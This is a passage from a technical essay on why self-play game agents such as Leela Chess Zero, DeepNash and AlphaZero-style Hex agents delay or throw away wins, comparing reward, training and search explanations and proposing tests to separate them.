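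The comparison between the plain and hand-tuned rewards is the closest to a direct test, and it supports the reward explanation. With the same game and learning method, a larger reward for quick wins led to prompt finishes much sooner, even though a win in 11 plies was worth only 0.022 more than a win in 15.

But the hand-tuned reward also makes the game easier to learn. As a king gets closer to a forced win, the expected reward rises a little with each useful move, which guides the agent towards the far end. The plain reward gives no such guidance among won positions. The agents with the hand-tuned reward may have stopped delaying partly because they learned the game sooner. The evaluation also favoured them because it used the reward they had trained on, as Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge.

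The plain reward also discourages time-outs, because a draw is rewarded less than a win. The slow unlearning of time-outs is therefore evidence about delay that prevents a win, and much weaker evidence about delay that doesn't reduce the reward, such as that seen in Hex.

Free delay barely changes the demerit score. Winning in 15 plies instead of 11 adds 4/180, or about 0.02 demerits, whereas letting a 20-ply win time out adds about 0.89. An agent that took four extra plies in each of its nine wins would get only 0.2 demerits.

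The score also adds faults in winning positions to faults in losing ones. Schmidt and colleagues attribute the plain agents' remaining demerits to weak resistance in lost positions. But losing four plies too early adds as many demerits as winning four plies too late, so readers can't tell from the total which fault remained. They would need separate totals for the nine winnable games and the nine lost ones.

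### The plateau near 5 demerits

Schmidt and colleagues describe a plateau near 5 demerits where an agent keeps making moves that preserve a theoretical win but delay the end until the game times out. If a typical win takes about 20 plies, 5 demerits correspond to time-outs in five or six of the nine winnable games. Even large mistakes in the nine lost games would add little to the score, because they could only make the agent lose somewhat sooner than necessary.

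Schmidt and colleagues report a plateau only for the agent with the rank reward and the bonus for winning. The plain agents also timed out in winning positions before they unlearned the habit, so they may have spent time near the same score, but the researchers write only that these agents took time to improve.

If the agent with the bonus was on this plateau, as seems likely, a tie in the reward can't explain why it delayed instead of finishing games for part of its training. A faster win always received a higher reward than a slower one. With α = 0.5, even the slowest win scored about 0.25 more than a time-out, whatever the mix of wins and losses in recent games.

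Randomness in the training games may have let the habit persist. An agent that usually preferred an idle move would still sometimes play a useful one, and a losing copy would sometimes blunder, so the habit wasted only a few moves and games rarely had to run to the limit. The test games had no such randomness and the opponent never blundered, so the agent could make idle moves for the whole game.

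The network may also have predicted the remaining length of the game poorly. The reward for speed affects this agent's search only through that prediction, so if the network predicts 15 more plies after both the quick move and the slow one, the search gives both the same value. The agent would then delay because it hadn't learned which move was faster.

Both explanations fit the fact that the agent eventually left the plateau, and the published results don't show which is right. Schmidt and colleagues report no repeated runs for this agent, and they write that it was slow to progress "in this case", so another run might have had no plateau. Still, this one example shows that an agent can delay under a reward that favours speed.

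The small size of the game limits how far any of these results carry over. Two kings on 27 squares, with either side to move, make only 1,404 arrangements, so a small network can learn nearly all of them. The search can also often reach the end of the game. In chess, a linear speed bonus spread over 500 plies would make a four-ply difference worth 0.008, well below the 0.06 error of Leela's network in the tablebase study. A bonus that worked quickly in the opposition game could therefore have no visible effect in chess.

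### Leela's moves-left prediction

Leela's developers also separated the length of the game from its result, but they kept length out of the reward. In 2020 they added the moves-left head, a part of the network that predicts how many plies remain. *UniMaia*, a paper on human-like chess programs, credits the idea to Forstén. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) describes the head as one convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers, with a single number as output. The separate value head still learns only from wins, draws and losses.

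The moves-left head learns from games Leela played, so it predicts how long a game will last given Leela's habits, not the length of the shortest win. If Leela plays many aimless moves in king-and-rook endings during training, the network should predict a long game even when a quick mate exists. The predictions can still help, as long as positions closer to mate tend to lead to shorter games.

When the search compares moves, it can add a small bonus for a shorter game to the usual selection score. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that AlphaZero has no such term. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the bonus applies only when the absolute value of Q, the search's estimate of the result, is above 0.80. By default, its size is

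bonus = min(0.03, slope × plies saved) × (1.65|Q| − 0.65Q²)

The slope sets how much each saved ply is worth, and the last factor is close to 1 whenever the bonus applies. When Leela is losing, the search rewards longer games instead.

The documentation lists the default slope as 0.00, probably a small number rounded to two decimals, because a slope of exactly zero would turn the bonus off. Leela Chess Zero gives a slope of 0.0027 for the program's final in season 26 of TCEC, a championship for chess programs. With that slope, the bonus reaches its maximum when a move saves about 11 plies.

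Suppose two winning moves both have Q = 0.95, but one is expected to end the game 10 plies sooner. That move gets a bonus of about 0.026. With the priors and exploration constant from the earlier worked example (0.85 for the slow move, 0.15 for the fast one and c = 1.25), the fast move catches up in visits after about 4,400 simulations. Without the bonus, it never would. Leela's exploration constant starts at 1.75 and grows with the search, so the fast move would need longer to catch up with the same priors.

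The limits on the bonus reduce the risk that Leela will lose a winning position by trying to win faster. A difference of 0.03 in Q corresponds to turning three wins in a hundred into draws. The bonus also can't correct a misjudgement as large as the one in the tablebase study. Users can allow a larger bonus. For a series of matches reported in *Lc0 26.2 10x128 nets vs Stockfish 12*, MMarco raised the cap to 0.1 and the threshold to 0.85.

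The Leela Chess Zero developers also planned to use the moves-left head's prediction when generating training games. In their 2020 announcement, they hoped this would teach the network to avoid shuffling even when later searches didn't use the search bonus. That could happen without any change to the reward, because the network learns its move priors from the search's visit counts. The moves-left head would then learn from the resulting shorter games.

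Kappe saw the head mainly as a cosmetic improvement. In the discussion that 123 started shortly before the release, he thought the T71 training run was already using it. His other suggestions also left the reward unchanged. One was to hand the endgame to a conventional chess engine, as the program Scorpio does once nine pieces remain. Another was to add a small evaluation bonus for material and pawn moves, which he had tried in an older version of Leela with "semi-pleasing" results.

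The evidence that the moves-left head works is mostly informal. In *Lc0 Game Length*, a 2021 discussion begun by Hamster, Brian Richardson reported that the head didn't seem to make Leela stronger but did tend to reduce its trolling. *UniMaia* (2026) states that the head reduces shuffling in decided positions, where many moves have similar values, but the paper is about human-like play, not this effect. *Neural Networks for Chess* described the head's usefulness as uncertain.

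A discussion among Leela's users shows why firmer figures are hard to find. Smith (2021), in *KataGo*, urged the project to borrow techniques from Wu's Go program. One user suggested in reply that the moves-left head was already such a technique, but regretted that the project lacked the measurements and experiments to tell whether it had helped. Smith also proposed changing the reward itself, so that a mate on move 20 would be worth more than one on move 197. Another user thought this might help Leela discover tactics in training, but warned that it would be of little use if it reduced the chance of winning.

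Richardson's impression, if right, suggests that many of Leela's delays came from choices between moves with nearly equal values, because a bonus of at most 0.03 has little effect when the values are far apart. These near-ties might come from a reward that gives every win the same value, from imprecise value estimates, or from both. The head also gives the search new information about which moves have led to shorter games. Leela might therefore improve because it can now recognise which moves make progress, and not only because the bonus rewards them.

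### DeepNash's repeated threats

DeepNash repeated moves in Stratego, a game with hidden information, without using a tree search. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10×10 board and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but not their ranks. When one piece attacks another, both players learn both ranks, and the weaker piece leaves the board.

Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained DeepNash entirely by self-play. Its network assigns a probability to each possible action, and the agent picks one at random according to those probabilities. On the games site Gravon, it won 42 of 50 ranked matches against people, placing third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings.

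Perolat and colleagues noticed that DeepNash often moved a piece back and forth between two squares to threaten an enemy piece that it already knew to be weaker. Each time the opponent moved the piece away, DeepNash threatened it again. Stratego's rules allow this up to a limit, but human opponents found it annoying, and the rules of the game's international federation may treat some cases as unsporting. In some test games against people, the habit led to a draw when DeepNash could have won. The researchers don't say how many.

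The reward permits this behaviour, because the paper's formula for the value of a position adds up future rewards without a discount. During training, the researchers added terms to the reward at every move to keep the policy close to an earlier version of itself, so training was not based purely on the final result. These terms shrink towards zero as the policy settles.

Repeating threats may even have increased DeepNash's reward in training. Perolat and colleagues found that DeepNash kept giving small probabilities to clear blunders, which an opponent could exploit by making waiting moves until one occurred. In self-play, the opponent is a copy with the same weakness. If the copy fails to save its piece once in 500 threats, 50 threats have almost a 10 per cent chance of winning it. A patient human wouldn't make that mistake, so a habit that won pieces in training would only waste time on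 Gravon. The researchers later trained DeepNash with its least likely actions removed, which would have reduced the advantage of repeating threats.

Waiting can also be good strategy in Stratego, because attacking reveals information. In one match, DeepNash had lost more valuable pieces than its opponent but had revealed none of its remaining pieces, and it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 per cent. In another, its policy gave no probability to capturing a 6 with a 9, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. An agent that delays an attack for this reason is protecting an advantage rather than showing indifference to time.

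The method for removing blunders could itself have made repetition more persistent. Before choosing each move, DeepNash drops actions with a probability below 0.03. It then goes through the rest from most to least likely, rounding each probability up to a multiple of 1/16 until the total reaches 1. Any action with a probability above 15/16, or about 0.94, becomes certain. If the network gave repeating a threat a probability of 0.95, DeepNash would repeat it every turn until a change in its inputs shifted the probabilities, whereas without the rounding it would do something else about once in 20 turns.

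### Altering the draw clock

Perolat and colleagues made two changes after training to stop the repetition. One is a rule that limits repeated threats by DeepNash but not by its opponent. DeepNash may threaten a piece by moving back and forth three times. After that, it may make only a single threat with the same piece against the same target in the same 2×2 area. If the target retreats, DeepNash can't immediately threaten it again unless its policy offers no other move.

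The other change, which they call eagerness, alters an input. In DeepNash's version of Stratego, a game is a draw after 2,000 moves in total or after 200 in a row without an attack. The network receives a number r that shows how much of the second limit has passed. It is 0 just after an attack and 1 when the game becomes a draw. In matches, the program replaces r with

r′ = 1 − (1 − r)^α

with α = 2. Since this squares the fraction of time remaining, half the time appears to be a quarter.

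| Moves since the last attack | True r | Altered r′ | Moves that r′ implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 38 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 88 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 150 |
| 150 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 188 |

The clock seems at first to run at twice its true speed, but it still starts at 0 and reaches 1 at the real limit. The other clock, which counts towards 2,000 moves, stays the same.

This can work only if the network has already learned to attack more readily as a draw approaches. Self-play could teach it to do so, because a winning player loses its advantage in a draw. Leela seemed to respond to the fifty-move rule this way in its long game against Stockfish. An agent trained on the final result has a reason to respond to the deadline, but not to act long before it.

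The eagerness setting would be good evidence for that account if changing r alone made DeepNash more active. Perolat and colleagues don't report such a comparison. They used the altered clock together with the limit on threats, so even a clear drop in repetition wouldn't show which change caused it. Making the agent attack early also has a disadvantage in Stratego, because it may reveal pieces that are better kept hidden.

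DeepNash's match results don't settle the question either. It won 42 of its 50 ranked games on Gravon, but the paper doesn't divide the other eight into draws and losses. The paper reports no draws in 800 games against each of five programs from an Australian university competition. However, those programs sometimes broke the rules on repetition, so the researchers allowed repeated moves and discarded any game drawn by endless repetition.

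To test the reward directly, the researchers would have had to train DeepNash again with a higher reward for quick wins. The original training took 7.21 million learning steps and used 768 of Google's TPU nodes for learning and 256 for playing games. Altering the clock required only a small change to an input.

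## Causes other than the reward

One of Schmidt and colleagues' agents seems to have kept delaying its wins even though quick wins earned it more, so equal rewards for quick and slow wins can't explain its delays. An agent may also delay because it hasn't learned how to finish, because its training was too short or left out the endgame, or because it uses the extra turns to work out its next moves.

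Equal rewards explain a choice only if the choice doesn't lower the agent's expected reward. A habit that does lower it must have another cause. If training removes a habit while the reward stays the same, the reward was at most part of the cause.

### What Leela knows about simple endgames

Haque and colleagues used tablebases to test how much Leela learns about endgames in training and how much it has to work out by search. They compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one had received 60 updates since random play, and the strong one was the run's best up to May 2021. In each position, Leela chose its move either from the network's priors alone or after a search of 400 simulations. The table gives the total mistakes across 54,031 positions with three pieces and about 20.6 million with four.

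| Network | Search | Mistakes, three pieces | Mistakes, four pieces | Error rate, four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 568 | 2,061,880 | 10% |
| Weak | 400 simulations | 13 | 171,936 | 0.8% |
| Strong | None | 5 | 47,581 | 0.2% |
| Strong | 400 simulations | 0 | 714 | 0.003% |

Each mistake worsened the result under perfect play, so Leela's reward discouraged these moves. Training from the weak network to the strong one removed about 98 per cent of the mistakes made without search in four-piece positions.

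The remaining mistakes occurred at a higher rate in unusual positions. King and queen usually beat king and rook, and only 3.4 per cent of the positions tested in that endgame were draws. The strong network by itself made mistakes in about 2 per cent of those draws but only about 0.15 per cent of the wins. Its error rate was also higher at distances from mate that few positions share. We would expect this if the network learns least about positions it rarely encounters in training. However, the researchers counted how often positions occur in the tablebase, and left counting them in Leela's training games to future work.

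Search corrected all the network's mistakes in that endgame when mate was close, but not all when it was far off. In one position with a pawn on each side, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. The network gave the pawn move a slightly higher prior (0.356 against 0.348) but a lower value (0.105 against 0.146), so the search favored the king move at first. Leela chose the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations, once the search was deep enough to confirm the win.

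These results don't explain Leela's trouble with a lone rook. With king and rook against king, the strong network made no mistakes even without search, and the weak network made none with search. But there are few ways to spoil that win in a single move, such as losing the rook or giving stalemate. An agent can avoid them all, and so have no mistakes counted, yet still be unable to drive the enemy king to the edge.

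### Mates that early networks missed

In March 2018, only a few weeks into Leela's training, Ellis complained in *Missing Mates* (2018) that it often misjudged simple mates in two or three moves. Another member of the project's forum replied that the reward explained this. Ellis answered that Leela was overlooking its opponent's mating threats, and so losing games, rather than choosing long mates over short ones.

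The contributor jkiliani blamed the priors, which can be too low for the search to try a mating move at all. The network was new, jkiliani wrote, and didn't yet rate the moves leading to mate as good candidates. The project's tests had shown that Leela could find a mate in one to which its network gave a low prior, because training adds random noise to the priors. The noise changes which moves the search tries but not the reward, so this result supports jkiliani's explanation.

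Ellis withdrew his first test of the network's understanding, acknowledging that he had accidentally edited the program so that it couldn't detect mates at all. He then collected a small set of mates in one from his games and tested successive networks on them. The 45th network still missed a few, but detection kept improving up to the 101st. Leela was learning from wins, draws and losses throughout, so more training with the same kind of reward was enough to reduce the problem.

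Leela's network learned little about checkmate despite playing hundreds of thousands of games. Gary Linscott, one of Leela's developers, explained that the network never trained on checkmated positions, because the program doesn't search once the game is over. It had to learn from the position just before, which is one position in a hundred in a game of 100 plies. Another member suggested that the signal from mating moves might therefore be too weak.

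Ignorance and indifference are hard to separate in the longer games that users posted. In April, the user Balthazar Beutelwolf described a game in which Leela played strongly for 50 moves, then missed a mate in three in almost every position, and eventually won. Either cause could explain the missed mates. The next day he reported that a later network was three pieces ahead of a weakened Stockfish but drew by repeating moves. A draw earns less reward than a win, so indifference between wins can't be the whole explanation. He suspected a weakness in the endgame, or possibly a bug in how Leela handled repetition.

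### Endgames missing from the training games

An agent may also fail to learn endgames because it rarely plays them in training. Playing out decided games takes computing time, so designers sometimes let a self-play program resign when its value estimate falls below a threshold.

Suppose the losing side resigns on ply 80 of games that would otherwise end in mate on ply 140. The last 60 plies (43 per cent of each game), including the mate, never enter the training data. The winner still receives +1 for reaching a position in which its opponent resigns, so it has no need to learn how to play on from there. Against an opponent that doesn't resign, the agent must finish the game in positions unlike those in its training.

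A discount would not help an agent that resigns, because it would only learn to reach the point of resignation sooner. Resigning can also preserve mistakes, because if the agent resigns a position it could have drawn, the recorded loss confirms its pessimistic estimate. Designers can reduce both problems by having the agent play a random share of games to the end, which gives it some endgames to learn from and shows how often it resigns too early.

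Resignation in training games does not explain why Leela missed checkmates in 2018. Ellis noted that more than 85 per cent of those games, over 700,000 by then, had ended in checkmate.

Braun's chess program is a better example of endgames missing from training data, although resignation wasn't why they were missing. The program started finishing its games after Braun put the endgames back and made other changes.

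### Lost wins in Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) tests whether AlphaZero's method finds perfect play in two games that a computer can solve exactly. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid of six rows and seven columns and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a rectangular board, together with every square below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

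The researchers trained a plain AlphaZero agent and a supervised version, whose loss has an extra term that raises the probability of the moves a perfect player would choose. Both agents search, play against themselves and learn values from game results in the same way. Each entry in the table shows how often an agent played a correct move in 60 self-play games from three training runs.

| Game | Plain AlphaZero | With supervision |
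|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% |

"Correct" means something different in each game. The Connect Four solver gives quicker wins higher scores. With m discs already on the board, a move that wins at once scores (43 − m)/2, rounded down, so a win with the 37th disc scores 3 and a win with the 39th scores 2. Only the highest-scoring moves count as correct, so a move that wins later or loses sooner than necessary is an error.

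In one Connect Four game that the paper prints move by move, the plain agent made eight errors. According to the solver's scores, five changed the result under perfect play, for example from a win to a draw. The other three changed only the speed of the result, with one delaying a win and two hastening a loss. Rewarding fast and slow results equally could explain those three. The supervised agent also learned from moves chosen partly for speed, so some of its improvement in Connect Four may be faster wins.

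Chomp is better evidence against the reward explanation. From a winning position, any move that leaves the opponent in a lost position counts as correct, no matter how long the game then lasts. Every error by the plain agent therefore gave up a winning position, which the reward already discouraged. Supervision removed most or all of these errors without changing the reward.

The plain agent also played perfectly in the paper's printed games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. On a square board, the first player can win by taking the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves an L with two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves in the other arm. No rule this simple is known for a 9×10 board, and the agent did not play perfectly there with the same reward and method.

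The agents may have trained too little. They learned from 7,000 games in Chomp and 14,000 in Connect Four, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. Kong and colleagues think that self-play gives the agent too weak a signal to learn perfect play, but acknowledge that their results don't fully isolate this cause. They didn't vary the size of the search or the network. The supervised agent played perfectly on the 10×11 board in games from the usual start, but in positions reached by random moves it was correct only 29 times out of 35.

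Self-play can also teach the network wrong values. In the plain agent's Connect Four games, 814 positions were lost for the player to move, but that player still won after 117 of them (14 per cent) because its opponent, a copy of itself, failed to take advantage. In training, such a game gives the lost position a label of +1. The rate was only 3 to 4 per cent in Chomp, where the plain agent played worse, so wrong labels alone can't explain the difference between the games.

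A spectator might think an agent that throws away wins in this way is careless or indifferent, although its reward clearly favoured the better move.

### More training in Generals.io

Generals.io is a browser game in which two players expand across a grid, raise armies and try to capture each other's base, the "general". Players see only their own cells and adjacent ones. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes an agent trained to imitate strong human players and then improved by self-play. When it was rewarded only for wins and losses, the agent soon spent most of its time gathering an army and attacking, and experienced players could fend it off.

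Reward shaping led the agent to take fewer unnecessary risks. The shaping potential compares the two players' land, armies and castles (cells that produce soldiers), so the agent earns intermediate rewards for building a material advantage. The shaped agent won 71.9 per cent of its games against the unshaped one.

The unshaped agent was apparently aggressive because it had not yet learned to maximise its reward for winning. Potential-based shaping removed the aggression, but such shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If the best policy avoids reckless attacks with shaping, it also avoids them without it. The shaping therefore appears to have helped the agent learn to maximise its original reward.

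A year later, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to superhuman play without reward shaping or human games. The agent received +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with γ = 1, and trained for seven days on four graphics processors, compared with 36 hours on one for the 2025 agent. In two months on the public ladder, it finished first in all ten weekly standings. It also beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, so experienced opponents could no longer rely on fending the agent off.

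The two agents also differ in their networks, starting points and training opponents, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training time. To do that, the researchers ran a controlled comparison on a smaller board, training four agents with shaping and four without, all with the same network and settings. After 24 hours, the shaped agents led by 150 Elo points on average and won 75 per cent of direct games. After 48 hours, their lead had fallen to about 90 points and their share of wins to 65 per cent.

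That average combines four pairs of agents, which the researchers matched by random seed. In two pairs the unshaped agent had caught up with the shaped one, and in the other two it still trailed by about 150 and 220 points. Straka and colleagues expect shaping to matter less with more training. Their final agent trained on roughly ten times as much play as the agents in this comparison, but they did not train a shaped agent on that much play.

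The comparison measured strength, not aggression. It shows that longer training can replace much of what shaping provides, at least in some runs. One can reasonably infer from the final agent's results that the reckless style disappears for the same reason, but nobody measured this directly.

### How the learning rule treats won positions

When several moves earn the same reward, which one becomes a habit depends partly on the learning rule. The 2026 Generals.io agent learns by a policy-gradient method, without tree search. The method raises the probability of moves that turned out better than the value estimate and lowers the probability of those that turned out worse. The difference between the outcome and the estimate is called the move's advantage.

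Suppose the agent is certain to win and values its position at exactly 1. With γ = 1, every move that keeps the win has a return of 1 and an advantage of 0, so the game's result doesn't push the move's probability up or down. The loss also contains an entropy bonus, which favours more even probabilities. Because the winning moves all have an advantage of 0, the bonus pushes them towards equal probability.

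AlphaZero's rule treats the same tie differently because, apart from the effect of noise, it preserves the network's existing priors. With the same reward, a policy-gradient agent should in principle switch among its safe moves, while an AlphaZero-type agent can settle on one slow move and keep playing it.

To save time, Straka and colleagues also trained only on the quarter of the moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. This discarded many moves from games that were already decided. In a separate test, agents trained on data filtered this way were 150 to 250 Elo points stronger after 24 hours than agents trained on all of it. But, like early resignation, the filter means that the network learns little about how to finish won games. The researchers don't report whether their agent finishes slowly.

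The opponents an agent trains against can also create habits. Straka and Schmid had each new agent play against its three most recent predecessors. When the predecessors sampled moves from their policies, the new agent focused on exploiting the resulting blunders instead of learning sounder play, so the researchers made the predecessors always play their most probable move. DeepNash's repeated threats in Stratego may have a similar cause.

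### Sokoban agents that pace

Sometimes an agent delays because waiting helps it. The clearest example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. Sokoban is single-player, so this isn't self-play, but the reward penalises every step, which means a faster solution earns more than a slower one.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied an agent that earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target, and loses 0.1 for every step. Its network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next. At the start of a level, the agent often walks in a circle back to where it began without moving any boxes, even though this lowers its reward.

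The researchers found that the agent uses the time it spends going in circles to plan. With a simple statistical model, they could read the agent's intended box movements from the network's internal activity, often dozens of steps ahead. When they altered that activity, the agent's moves changed to match, so the plan guides its behaviour. The plan became longer and more accurate over the first few steps of a level, and it changed 60 per cent faster while the agent was going in circles than at other times.

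To check that the agent circled to pass time and not to move, researchers trained it with an extra action that does nothing and carries a smaller penalty than a step. The agent then replaced some of its circling with standing still, but the total time it spent on the two was unchanged.

Extra thinking time helps in Sokoban because a wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which introduced this type of agent, reported that its agents solved about 5 per cent more medium-difficulty levels when the experimenters made them wait for up to ten steps at the start. Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7 per cent from six such steps. In levels where placing the first box too early can block the solution, the extra time stopped the agent from making that mistake.

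A rough calculation shows why an agent might accept the penalty. If it places all four boxes and finishes in 40 steps, it earns 4 + 10 − 4 = 10 points. If it places three boxes, gets stuck and reaches a limit of 120 steps, it earns 3 − 12 = −9. Six steps of pacing reduce the score by 0.6 points. Ignoring any discount, they still raise the expected score if they increase the chance of solving the level by more than about three percentage points. The reward therefore favours pacing on hard levels, because pacing improves the agent's chances.

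*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, a 2026 study, adds some indirect support. It compared Sokoban agents that carry information between steps with agents that don't. Those that carry information did best with only two to four network layers per step, while the others benefited from more. Apparently, a shallow network with memory can spread its planning over several steps instead of completing it in one.

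The networks in AlphaZero, Leela and the Hex agent have no such memory, although a waiting move gives them another search on the next turn. The extra search could help an agent that hasn't yet found the win, but it can't explain the delay in the hand-composed Hex endgame, where the search had already found the immediate win and valued it at 1.

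## Tests that tell the explanations apart

Watching an agent pass up a quick win doesn't show why it did so. The agent may be indifferent to speed, may not have recognised the quick win, may expect the slow route to be safer, or may have acquired a preference for the slow move itself. These causes all lead to the same move in that position, but can lead to different moves once an experimenter changes the position, the rules or the training.

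### Forced positions

In a forced position, only the move under study avoids defeat. To create one, the experimenter takes a position with a quick and a slow win and adds a threat by the opponent, so that the slow move loses. An agent that delayed because it was indifferent between the two wins should switch to the quick move, but one that hadn't recognised the quick move should still miss it.

Lovering and colleagues generated 100 such Hex boards for each of seven patterns, including the bridge. Their program put the pattern at a random place on the board, joined it to the attacker's edges and ran the defender's chains up to it. It then added random stones to make the position legal. In the bridge test, White plays into one of the two empty cells that link Black's stones. Black wins by filling the other cell but loses by playing anywhere else, because White then fills that cell.

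By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns to win. It made the expected moves less often on boards without the defender's chains, where ignoring White's move doesn't immediately lose the game. The researchers attribute this to the agent taking a longer route to victory, so it seems to know the winning moves but skip them when it can still win without them.

Forcing the position breaks the tie between the moves. In the earlier worked example with c = 1.25, the delaying move had a prior of 0.85 and received 85 per cent of 64 visits. If that move loses and the search values it at −1, it gets only about 3 of the 64. An agent with a very lopsided prior can therefore pass the test, and so can one with a real preference for delay, provided it prefers winning more. The test separates ignorance from the other causes but can't separate those causes from one another.

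An agent without the relevant knowledge can pass too, because the forced board makes the correct move easier to find by search. White threatens to win on the next turn, so even a small search should find that every move except the correct one loses. Testing the network without search guards against this. When Lovering and colleagues did so, the network's pass rate rose during training, though later than the pass rate with search.

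Another weakness, they point out, is that all their forced boards could be read as tests of blocking. The move that completes Black's chain also stops White's, so an agent that knew only how to block would pass. The pass rates differed somewhat between patterns, which suggests that the patterns themselves mattered.

A failure on an unforced board may do more than delay the win. If Black ignores White's move into the bridge, White can cut it, and Black must then find another way to win. The experimenter should play every failed board to the end and count how often the agent still wins, because only those wins are evidence of indifference.

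The chess equivalent is a position where the agent can give mate but will be mated next turn if it doesn't. The early Leela networks that overlooked mating threats would probably have failed many such tests.

### Dead cells

Forced positions can't test the habit of filling dead cells, because filling a cell that can't affect the result can never be the only move that avoids defeat. An experimenter could make it a losing move by setting up a threat that the agent must answer immediately. But any other move that failed to answer the threat would also lose, so an agent that avoided the dead cell might only have noticed the threat.

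Lovering and colleagues added no threats to their boards with dead and captured cells. On these boards, the agent filled the useless cell at some point in 25 per cent of the tests. The researchers call the agent "either blind or agnostic", meaning that it can overlook winning moves or be indifferent to them, and they discuss dead cells as an example. An agent will sometimes fill a useless cell if it can't tell that the cell is useless, or if it can tell but loses nothing by filling it.

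The rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the board has 40 empty cells and the game lasts another 16 moves. Players choosing at random would fill any particular cell in 40 per cent of games, so a rate of 25 per cent would show that the agent partly avoids dead cells. If the game lasted only 8 more moves, random players would fill the cell in 20 per cent of games, and a rate of 25 per cent would show no sign of avoidance.

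The network's value estimates could help separate blindness from indifference. The test would use a balanced position with two dead cells, one holding a black stone and the other a white stone, and compare the network's estimates before and after the two stones are exchanged. Neither cell can affect the result, so a network that recognises both as dead should give the two boards the same value, while one that doesn't will often give them different values. The position must be balanced because both estimates would be close to 1 in a won position. Exchanging stones in ordinary cells would show how large a difference to expect when the cells matter.

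If the network passed this test and the agent still filled dead cells, indifference would be the better explanation. The test needs no new training, and the Hex agents are public.

### Probes and control boards

Researchers can also look for an agent's knowledge in its network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of the unit activities in one layer to predict whether a pattern is on the board. A probe should find the winning pattern easily if the agent knows it but is indifferent to quick wins, and should not if the agent is ignorant of it.

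Lovering and colleagues made 2,500 boards for each pattern. They used about 2,000 to train a separate probe for every layer and 500 to test the probes. On the boards without the pattern, they scattered the stones that would have formed it, so the probes couldn't succeed by counting stones.

A probe may still succeed by learning the pattern itself instead of finding it in the network. To allow for this, the researchers made control boards by moving each cell's contents to another cell, in the same way on every board. The control boards contain the same information, but their patterns mean nothing in Hex. The researchers ran these boards through the network and trained new probes to predict the original labels. They subtracted the control probe's accuracy from the original probe's and called the difference selectivity. For example, accuracies of 90 per cent on real boards and 70 per cent on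 control boards would give a selectivity of 20 percentage points.

Selectivity was high for patterns that could win the game at once and lower for dead and captured cells, which suggests that the agent recognises quick wins but is partly blind to useless cells. However, indifference may have caused some of that blindness, because the reward gives the network little reason to learn which cells are useless if filling them rarely changes the result.

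A network can have the information even when selectivity is low. The ladder patterns in Hex occur in only a few places along the edges, and probes detected them easily even on control boards. Selectivity was low because it is calculated by subtracting this high control score from the probe's original score.

High selectivity doesn't show that the agent uses the information either. The input board contains everything needed to recognise a bridge, and a layer may pass some of this on without any later layer using it. To show that the agent does use it, an experimenter has to alter the layer's activity and see whether the agent's move changes, as researchers did with the Sokoban agent's plans. Lovering and colleagues didn't do this, nor did they check whether the agent misplays the boards on which it fails to recognise the pattern.

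### Exact solutions

Where a tablebase or solver covers the position, an experimenter can grade every move by the winning side. Let D be the number of plies to mate with best play by both sides. The best move reduces D by 1, so the waste of any move that keeps the win is

waste = (D after the move + 1) − D before the move

Suppose the agent can force mate in 9 plies. A move that leaves a mate in 8 wastes nothing, and one that leaves a mate in 14 wastes 6 plies. A move that leaves a draw gives up the win, and the experimenter should count it separately. If the loser defends perfectly, the total waste over a game equals the number of extra plies the win took.

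Indifference predicts a lot of waste but very few thrown-away wins, while ignorance predicts both waste and thrown-away wins, particularly in positions the agent has rarely met. Haque and colleagues counted only thrown-away results in Leela's endgames, so their error rates don't measure waste.

Kong and colleagues combined moves that delayed a win and moves that changed the result into one error count for Connect Four. Their plain agent made at least one error in each of its 60 games. The researchers conclude that it hadn't identified the right opening move, which is a serious error because the first player can force a win only by opening in the middle column.

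The solver's scores would allow a finer count that separates changed results from delays. The sign of a score gives the result, and its size shows how soon the game will end. Grading the same games by sign alone would identify the changed results, and comparing sizes where the sign stayed the same would identify the delays.

An agent that wastes moves may be cautious rather than indifferent to how fast it wins. The solver assumes perfect play after each move, but the agent makes mistakes, so it may find a slow win easier to carry out than a fast one. To test for this, the experimenter can have the agent play several hundred games from the position after each of the two moves. If it wins more often after the slow move, it had a reason to choose that move.

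The agent may also correctly evaluate its position as winning without having found the fastest win. The clearest tests therefore use positions where its search has already reached the quick win and scored it by the rules of the game. In chess, the experimenter must also account for the fifty-move counter, which distance-to-mate figures generally leave out.

### A price on delay

If an agent delays because speed makes no difference to its reward, a small penalty for delay should stop it. One way to penalize delay is to change the rules so that each slow move ends the game in a draw with probability p. The slow move is then worth 1 − p, while the quick win is still worth 1. The experimenter adds this rule to the search, increases p from zero and records how often the agent still delays.

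An agent that is indifferent between a quick win and a slow one should stop delaying when the penalty for delay is small. One that prefers delay should continue until the penalty exceeds the value it places on delay. A cautious agent should stop when the added risk outweighs the safety it expects from the slow route, and an agent that hasn't found the quick win should keep delaying however large the penalty is.

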